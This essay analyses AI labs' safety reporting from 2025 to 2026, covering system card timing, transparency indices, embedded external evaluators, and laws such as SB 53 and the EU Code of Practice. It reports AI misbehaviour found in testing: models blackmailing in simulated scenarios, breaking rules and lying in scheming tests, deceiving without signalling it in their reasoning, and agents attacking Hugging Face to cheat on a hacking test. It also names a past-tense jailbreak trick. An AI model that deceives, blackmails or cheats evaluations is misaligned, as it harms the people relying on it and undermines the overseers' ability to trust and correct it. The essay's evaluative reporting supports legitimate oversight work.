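Forkast also complained in its headline that SpaceXAI "still won't document" what its model does autonomously, and this complaint is better supported. The company again said the card's main purpose was to detail capabilities, and again included no section on loss of control. It did describe one piece of autonomous work, in which an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service run faster. The model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which now run in production. SpaceXAI presented this as evidence of usefulness and did not discuss what it might mean for the risk of AI systems that improve themselves.

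The card is better than the previous one in other ways. Most safety tables now have a column for Grok 4.5, including where the new model did worse. Compliance on one jailbreak test rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, failures on self-harm conversations from 0.50% to 0.84%, and dishonesty on the regraded MASK from 0.67% to 1.90%. The list of changes is an improvement on July's silent revision, but SpaceXAI named the corrected results, among them MASK, self-harm and an internal hacking test, without giving the old values. Readers who hadn't saved the first version couldn't tell whether the errors had made the model look better.

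### Where the peer critics went

No current employee of a rival lab appears to have drawn press attention by criticising these later releases. The complaints that got noticed came from Stein-Perlman, who runs an independent site, from Zvi, who agreed with him, and from former staff and the trade press. Peer criticism of xAI's documents was therefore much weaker than in July 2025, and there may have been almost none.

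xAI had not become blameless, since by Marks's standard it fell short again with Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. The Grok Code Fast 1 breach was as easy to check as a missing card, since it needed only two public documents and the knowledge that 71.9 is more than 50.

One likely reason for the quiet is that "xAI published nothing" makes a simple post, while "xAI dropped its alignment audit between April and July" needs explaining and would interest few people outside the field. Rivals also had troubles of their own in the summer of 2026, including Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5. The business relationship had changed too. Park reports that SpaceXAI earns more than 95% of its revenue by renting computing power to Google and Anthropic. If that is right, an Anthropic researcher who criticized Grok's safety record in 2026 would have been criticizing an important supplier. There is no evidence that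 this kept anyone quiet, but it gave Anthropic a reason for tact that it did not have when Marks wrote his posts.

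## Did other companies' safety reports come sooner and say more?

Google improved the most in both timing and detail. It published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after release, but it released Gemini 4 Argon, its October 2026 flagship, with a same-day card and a 217-page safety report. Anthropic was already publishing long cards on launch day in spring 2025. OpenAI generally does so for its flagships, and Meta's record is too incomplete to show a trend.

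### Reporting lags since spring 2025

The table counts from the day ordinary customers, paying or not, could first use a model, even if the company called it a preview, a beta or an experiment. Access for a few chosen partners doesn't count.

Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on 16 April 2025, 22 days after the public got access to the model on 25 March. The same card would count as early if the delay were measured from the release of the production version, as Google's explanation at the time implied.

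| Company | Model | First public access | First card | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | none |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | by 13 October 2026 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish one | no card |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
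| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | by 22 September 2026 | under three weeks, probably none |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | none |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | with the model files | apparently none |
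| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | unconfirmed | unknown |

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its cards, shows only when Google last changed each one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that was 27 June 2025, 94 days after launch, but the card may have first appeared earlier. For Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, the date shown is the launch date, so their cards must have been out by then.

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro to developers as a preview and published its card without waiting for the production version. Its old practice still shows in the list, where Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

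The GPT-4.1 row shows a weakness in the measure. A card that doesn't exist has no lag, so a company that publishes nothing is left out of any average, while one that publishes late makes its average worse.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026 and planned to give ChatGPT subscribers access over the following days. It probably published the model's system card at launch, as it did for GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The card was public by 22 September, when OpenAI logged a correction to it.

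Meta is the hardest to judge. It released another model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, the same week as Argon. In his weekly round-up *AI #190*, Zvi credited Google with "a robust safety report" but mentioned only benchmarks for Muse Wonder. That hints at a difference between the companies, but the omission doesn't prove that Meta published no report.

### Models that reach partners first

The lag between Argon's release and its card depends on what counts as public. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google introduced the model on 30 September and limited it to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking abilities. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* says this group, the Fairwind Program, consists of governments and trusted partners. Paying subscribers and developers got the model on 13 October. Counted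 from when the first partner got access, the lag could be up to 13 days, depending on whether Google had an earlier version of the card online.

OpenAI also staggered a release that summer. At the US government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch on 9 July so that officials could assess what the model could do, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

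Staged release makes a lag of zero easier to achieve, because the company gets extra weeks to write the card while selected customers already have the model. It is still sensible for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and people who can't use a model have less need of its card. The measure also excludes use inside the company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before employees use a model widely, rather than afterwards.

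### What Google added

Google's seven-page model card from April 2025 had no red-teaming results. For Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Google divides the main risks of misuse into weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), hacking and harmful manipulation. For each, it describes how the harm might happen, then assesses the model against its "critical capability levels", the danger thresholds in its safety framework. Separate sections cover how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and whether the model notices tests or deliberately underperforms on them. Google also assesses loss of control, which xAI dropped from its cards in July 2026. Google found that Argon has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, though the model is automating some parts of the work.

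In *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of the two documents, Zvi welcomed the length but found the long report frustrating. He often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also found that Google compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whichever made the new model look better. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users.

This is a milder form of the problem with the relative scores in the April 2025 card. Readers now get far more information, but Google still chooses the comparisons.

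### The AI Transparency Atlas

Three groups of outsiders have tried to score what companies disclose. The cheapest attempt is by Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, who had AI systems do the grading:

1. They drew up a list of topics that documentation should cover, and gave each a weight. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points out of 100 and critical risk 20. Training data is worth 15.
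2. For each model and topic, a program searched the public web, including cards, blog posts and code repositories.
3. Three language models independently marked the topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decided.

The researchers graded 50 models for under $3. The text lists xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at 80%, while a figure caption also includes Meta. Most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deception, which was worth four points per model. Together they lost 148 of the 200 available points.

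I would not put much weight on the company scores. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison of the program's grades with human ones, and they describe 23 subsections, but their table of weights has 36 rows. More importantly, the program checks whether a company wrote about a topic in detail but cannot judge the quality of the testing. xAI's high score is therefore consistent with its late-2025 cards, which covered refusals, deception and dangerous knowledge in some detail.

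The Atlas also can't show change over time, because it is a single snapshot from December 2025.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tracked companies' transparency for longer. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The 2025 edition was still the latest one described in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) in October 2026.

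Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists scores by company. Aigazine is a minor outlet, but with xAI's 14 added, its figures average 40.69, exactly the published mean. The changes since 2024 come from Wan and colleagues:

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
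| xAI | 14 | new |

The average fell partly because the set of companies changed. The four newcomers, including xAI, average 21.5, while the nine companies that the researchers scored in both years average 49.

Stanford CRFM also changed the indicators for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and made several harder to meet, according to the results page. Only 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and Anthropic was among those that stopped. In 2024 companies had gained points by disclosing new facts in these reports, so a lower score in 2025 can mean that a company declined to submit one.

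Even so, the researchers found some real regressions, in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. A different standard also can't easily explain why Meta fell by 29 points and Google by six.

Most of the points have little to do with a system card's safety tests. More than a third of the indicators concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually do publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. So a company can publish a much better safety report and still lose points, which is probably what happened to Google in 2025.

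Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. A colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies on their general conduct in several editions, and the last three span the whole period since the criticism of Grok 4. These are the overall grades for the five labs discussed here:

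| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D | F |

The three editions covered seven, then eight, then nine companies. In December 2025, none scored above a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, The Independent reported. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached D+ on that measure.

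xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and complained that crossing one of its danger thresholds had no defined effect on whether it released a model. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released after it failed the company's honesty limit, is an example of the second problem.

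xAI's fall shows how loosely the grades track publication. It had a D in July 2025, before it had published a single system card. By 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, xAI had published five cards and two finished frameworks, including its best card, and its grade was an F.

#### Who grades, and on what

Seven volunteers graded the July 2026 edition, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. They read a file of public evidence on 37 indicators, plus answers to a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Each reviewer chose their own weights and graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the results. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

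Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its apparent decline since December could be noise. So could part of xAI's drop to an F, since its score of 0.65 was just short of a D−.

The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Two of the ten indicators for "information sharing" measure a company's dealings with the institute itself, namely whether it answered the survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. xAI did not answer the survey.

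These points weaken the index as a measure of how good a company's reports are. They matter less for its main finding on policy, which anyone can check against the companies' documents.

#### Weaker promises behind longer reports

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and asked Anthropic in particular to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

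If a company's safety framework once required it to stop at a threshold and now lets it continue when a rival is close behind, the same test result has less effect. Readers can then learn less from the system card about what the company will do next, even if the card is prompt, detailed and honest.

The labs can defend the change by arguing that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, and that a promise no company would keep is worth little. But they should have said so before making the promise. Readers who relied on the old wording when they judged a card were relying on a commitment the company could withdraw.

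### Did timing and content improve together?

Google's model cards now come out on launch day and cover dangerous capabilities in detail, which they did not do in April 2025. The six-point fall in the transparency index doesn't contradict this, because that edition of the index came out before Argon and mostly measures other things.

Anthropic was already publishing its safety reports without delay, and they got longer. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long, and the one for Claude Fable 5 was 319. Over the same period, Anthropic weakened its commitment to act on its reports.

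OpenAI's timing improved mainly in that none of its later flagships in the table launched without a safety report, as GPT-4.1 had. Mamirov and colleagues judged that GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluation sections of the five frontier models whose documents they read closely. In the same month, Wan and colleagues lowered OpenAI's general transparency score by 14 points. Both findings can be right, since a company can report many more safety tests while saying less about how it built the model.

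Meta's transparency score halved between 2024 and 2025, but the company rose in the safety index in 2026 after publishing a fuller framework. The two measures cover different years and different things, so Meta may have become more secretive about its models and later more open about its policy. The first Muse Spark card has no confirmed date, so Meta's timing could have improved or worsened.

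## Did criticism between companies lead to more testing by outsiders?

Outsiders had deeper access to frontier labs at the end of 2026 than in early 2025, but no company is known to have granted it because a rival's employee complained. Rivals affected outside testing in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. In September 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

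### Why a company's own card leaves the question open

Even Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon is Google's account of its own model. A developer chooses which tests to run, which version to test and which results to publish, and when outsiders take part, it can summarise their findings in its own words. So readers need to know who the outside testers were, what access they had, whether they tested the model before release, and whether they published their own findings.

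Testing just before a release can also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often got only the final version of a model, which the company may already have been using internally for a long time. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a hacking test. The attack happened much earlier in development than when outsiders usually get a model. Apollo's business is this kind of testing, so it would gain from more of it, but the example supports its argument.

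### Who tested the latest models

OpenAI has the best-documented case, since SecureBio published its own account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

Anthropic gave METR an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, including a section of its February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on this private evidence. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and the update, explained the differences, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

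SpaceXAI disclosed much less about its outside testers. In its Grok 4.6 card it wrote that it had given an unrestricted version to "third-party evaluators", who corroborated its own findings on hacking. It didn't name them, say when they did the work or quote any of their results. Yet it thanked 14 partners by name at the end of the card, nearly all for benchmarks of coding, office work or engineering. The only safety result it credited to a named outsider was Scale AI's test of how the model handles radiological and nuclear questions. The hacking testers may have asked for anonymity, but if they didn't, it is odd that SpaceXAI named those who tested Grok on legal work and not those who tested it on hacking.

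The clearest evidence for Google and Meta comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. xAI did not take part.

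| Company | Best-documented recent outside testing | Timing | Testers' own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SecureBio, on GPT-6.2 Astra | before release | yes, 15 days after release |
| Anthropic | METR, on an early Mythos 5.2 and on a risk report | before release, for Mythos 5.2 | yes, on the risk report |
| Google | METR, on internal models | February to March 2026 | yes |
| Meta | METR, on internal models | February to March 2026 | yes |
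| SpaceXAI | unnamed testers and Scale AI, on Grok 4.6 | not stated | no sign of one |

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

When Marks and Barak criticised xAI in July 2025, they had little more evidence than a missing document and some bad answers. By then their own employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to criticise each other's models and were doing so with systematic evidence. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*), so the Grok 4 dispute can't have prompted the exercise. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, and Marks commented on Anthropic's write-up before it came out.

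Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The public could already use all six models. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's models and on its own. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's largest test worked in three steps:

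1. A version of Claude invented a scenario from one of 250 starting prompts and played the user.
2. It held a long conversation with the model under test. Anthropic pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 of 80 turns.
3. Another copy of Claude scored each conversation for traits such as flattery or willingness to help with crime, usually without knowing which model it was judging.

OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most of these measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when their instructions encouraged them to comply. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web and plan attacks on sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3 had some trouble with flattery, and all of them sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

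In a separate set of scenarios that gave a model a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, o3 resorted to it 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so it warned against comparing their rates with those of other models.

In April, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Four months later, Anthropic published evidence that GPT-4.1, with some filters relaxed, would explain how to turn anthrax into a weapon. Anthropic didn't test the full ChatGPT product, so ordinary users might never have received such an answer. But the result undermines OpenAI's argument for not publishing a report.

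#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests on the Claude models:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were the best of all those tested at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them. Both matched o3's perfect score on keeping a password secret.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and the trick that worked best on them was to ask how people did something in the past.
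- **Made-up facts.** Without web search, the Claude models declined up to 70% of factual questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also invented more.
- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each to see whether a model would break a rule and lie about it. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

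OpenAI also noticed that o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using such language. If that holds generally, Opus 4's deception would be harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

#### Comments and limits

The companies were polite but open about the problems they found. Anthropic was "somewhat concerned" about misuse and flattery in every model but o3, including its own. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay "specific attention" to Claude's handling of factual questions, and wrote that labs must "continue to hold each other accountable". Both companies also pointed out that they had since released better models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but neither had tested the other's new model.

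Each company's testing setup affected the scores. Anthropic had all the models use tools through a text-based format it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had built most of its scheming tasks to catch its own smaller models, which may have made the Claude models look better. OpenAI's automatic grader also marked some careful refusals by Claude as failures, and after checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that this accounted for most of the jailbreak gap. Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

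The design's bigger weakness as outside testing was that it covered models that were already public, so the results couldn't delay a launch, and it tested how the models behave rather than whether they could give an expert real help with a weapon. The two companies also exchanged results before publishing, which helps catch mistakes but gives each side a chance to soften the other's wording.

Even so, this was better criticism than any post on X. Both labs ran the same tests on their own models, and each published results in which the other's models did better. But the exercise required the labs' consent, and only two agreed. xAI, the lab that most needed checking that summer, did not take part.

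Anthropic and OpenAI probably didn't hold a second round of joint tests, since reports on outside testing at the two companies in 2026 don't mention one. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would work better at scale. Commercial rivalry was another obstacle. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use.

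### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same promise, saying evaluators would have "employee-like access". At the end of the month, several large American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

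Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

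Anthropic made a stronger appointment on 15 October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working as an evaluator. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said of METR's six-person team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he preferred the arrangement to nothing. It is an advance on the Hugging Face investigation, for which two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI's offices.

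#### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI took a month longer. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

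On 16 November it announced four:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

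The assessors have some access to OpenAI, but much less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It replied to critics that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

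The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to discuss these limits as an essential part of the deal. It should at least let readers tell an incomplete investigation from a reassuring one.

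By early December, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its agreements, but there was still little to judge. Apollo's four months of work run into March 2027, and Transluce's six weeks end around the end of December.

### Matching a promise and shaming a rival

Altman's promise was easier to enforce than anything Marks or Barak could demand of xAI. Marks and Barak had to persuade people that publishing a card was normal practice and that xAI ought to follow it, whereas Altman had accepted the standard himself in three quotable words. When OpenAI's terms came out, Korbak only had to compare them with the September promise, which he called "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He had reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms showed the gap he described.

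Matching a rival also spares a company from admitting fault. A lab that publishes a card after a rival's rebuke seems to concede the point, but it can copy a rival's good idea and still present itself as a leader. This may be why OpenAI responded so fast. However, a company can easily match a promise in words and then decide how much of it to deliver. Companies can also match each other by weakening their commitments, as they did when they made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do.

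It's hard to say how much Anthropic's example mattered. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and would probably have offered outside scrutiny anyway. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. New legal duties to report on outside testing were another reason to arrange it. Anthropic's pledge probably mainly influenced the form of OpenAI's promise, which was to have evaluators work inside the company.

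Rival researchers barely tried to shame companies into more outside testing. Barak didn't include it in his list of necessary habits, and Marks didn't mention it in the passages reporters quoted. British lawmakers and PauseAI did complain about a lack of outside testing, in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The closest thing to evidence that peer criticism led to outside testing is xAI's first model card, which reports outside tests of Grok 4's hacking ability. But xAI didn't date the tests, so they may have been finished before anyone criticized the company. In that case, the criticism at most got xAI to mention them.

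## How much of the change did peer criticism cause?

Peer criticism probably had its largest effect on the system card that xAI published for Grok 4 in August 2025. Even in this case the evidence is circumstantial, because xAI has never explained why it published the card and was under several other pressures in the same few weeks.

The best evidence for the critics' influence is xAI's earlier behaviour. As Nolan reported in July 2025, the company had also released previous versions of Grok without disclosing any safety testing. No researcher at a rival lab appears to have made news by complaining then, and no card followed. After Marks and Barak complained about Grok 4, xAI published a card within six weeks. The comparison would be convincing if nothing else had changed, but a good deal had:

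| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, is before California's legislature |
| about 10 May 2025 | xAI misses its own deadline for a finished safety framework |
| 17 June 2025 | Experts advising California's governor recommend safety reports for released models |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes out |
| 13 and 15 July 2025 | Marks and Barak post their criticism |
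| 31 July 2025 | xAI says it will sign the Code's safety chapter |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's rules for general-purpose AI start to apply |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes its first card and its finished framework |
| 29 September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

### Reputation

A company could lose recruits, customers or the goodwill of officials after a public rebuke, and might publish a card to limit the damage. Good evidence of this would be researchers who turned down jobs at xAI over its secrecy, customers who demanded a card before buying, or officials who raised the matter with the company, but no such cases have come to light.

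California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated xAI over sexualised images that Grok had produced of adults and possibly minors, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on an interview he gave Reuters. The investigation was not about xAI's safety disclosures.

Outside graders claim some influence of this kind. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in July 2026 that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies now answer it. His institute runs the survey, so he has an obvious reason to think it is influential. xAI did not answer, which suggests that such pressure works best on companies that want a good reputation for safety.

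### A visible norm

Critics can also state what companies normally do, so that a company that doesn't stands out. If the July posts worked this way, we would expect people to have started treating a launch-day card as a duty afterwards, or xAI to have cited industry practice when it published its card.

Marks appealed to industry practice, and Fortune repeated the point. But Transformer and Fortune had already judged Google by the same standard in the spring, so the two researchers were applying an existing norm to a company that had not yet been held to it.

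California later wrote the norm into law with help from a competitor. In a letter supporting the bill, SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft but not xAI or Meta. Anthropic warned that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces the letter.

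Marks had made much the same complaint, but Anthropic made it as a company and asked for a rule. I think this was more effective, because a company that ignores its critics still has to obey the law. Anthropic could make the argument only because it and others had been publishing cards for years, so this practice probably influenced the law more than any post about a company that hadn't published one.

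### Facts for reporters and lawmakers

The link to the press is the best documented of the three, since several outlets reported the posts within days. Willison had already noticed the central fact, but the researchers added expertise and made the story more newsworthy, because competitors rarely criticise each other by name.

The link to lawmakers looks much weaker. The Assembly committee's 29-page analysis is dated 11 September 2025, eight weeks after the posts. Its 43 footnotes cite newspapers, academic papers and two system cards, but it never mentions xAI or Grok 4. The committee relied mainly on the governor's expert working group, which three weeks before Grok 4 came out had recommended reports on released models. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) likewise credit the working group's report and testimony at hearings.

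The bill was also well advanced by July. In a letter of 12 July, the day before Marks posted, business groups disputed its deadline for reporting safety incidents.

Outside critics have a clearer connection to SB 53, which would bind all the companies they had criticised. The Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Thomas Woodside had criticised Google's April card, was one of its sponsors. The registered supporters included the Midas Project, which had pointed out that xAI's framework was overdue, as well as AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which had also criticised particular companies.

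### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline lose the legal certainty signatories get. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models.

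xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter on 31 July, 18 days after Marks's post and 16 after Barak's. The timing looks suggestive until one sees who else was deciding that week. Google had agreed to sign the day before, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The EU rules applied to both companies from 2 August, and that date is enough to explain both announcements.

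xAI's choice of chapter might be more informative. It attributed that choice to its objections to the other parts of the Act and the Code, which it called "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and to the copyright provisions, which it called an over-reach, though it could also have signed the safety chapter to answer critics of its safety record. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that xAI signed only this chapter and will have to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that xAI stated in a July 2026 filing that it had not signed the Code. This seems to conflict with the Commission's account, but xAI may have meant the Code as a whole.

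The Code is a better explanation for xAI's safety framework than for the Grok 4 card. A company that promises the EU to manage severe risks needs a policy for doing so, and xAI finished its policy 18 days after the rules began to apply. xAI was under much less pressure to publish a card for Grok 4, which was already on the market. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for existing models. Companies also use the Code to satisfy a regulator rather than to inform the public.

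So EU law probably did not force xAI to publish the card that August. The remaining explanations are pressure from rival researchers, the press and campaign groups, or a plan xAI already had. Hendrycks had said in July that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, so it may have had results ready to write up.

### SB 53

SB 53 closes several of the gaps in the earlier voluntary promises. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. A system card will do. The report has to summarise:

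- the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps the company took to follow its own safety framework

OpenAI excused the missing GPT-4.1 report by saying it had better models. That argument would not work under SB 53, which looks at how much computing power a company used in training, regardless of a model's rank. SB 53 allows redactions, but the company must describe and justify them, which is stricter than the exception in the Seoul text.

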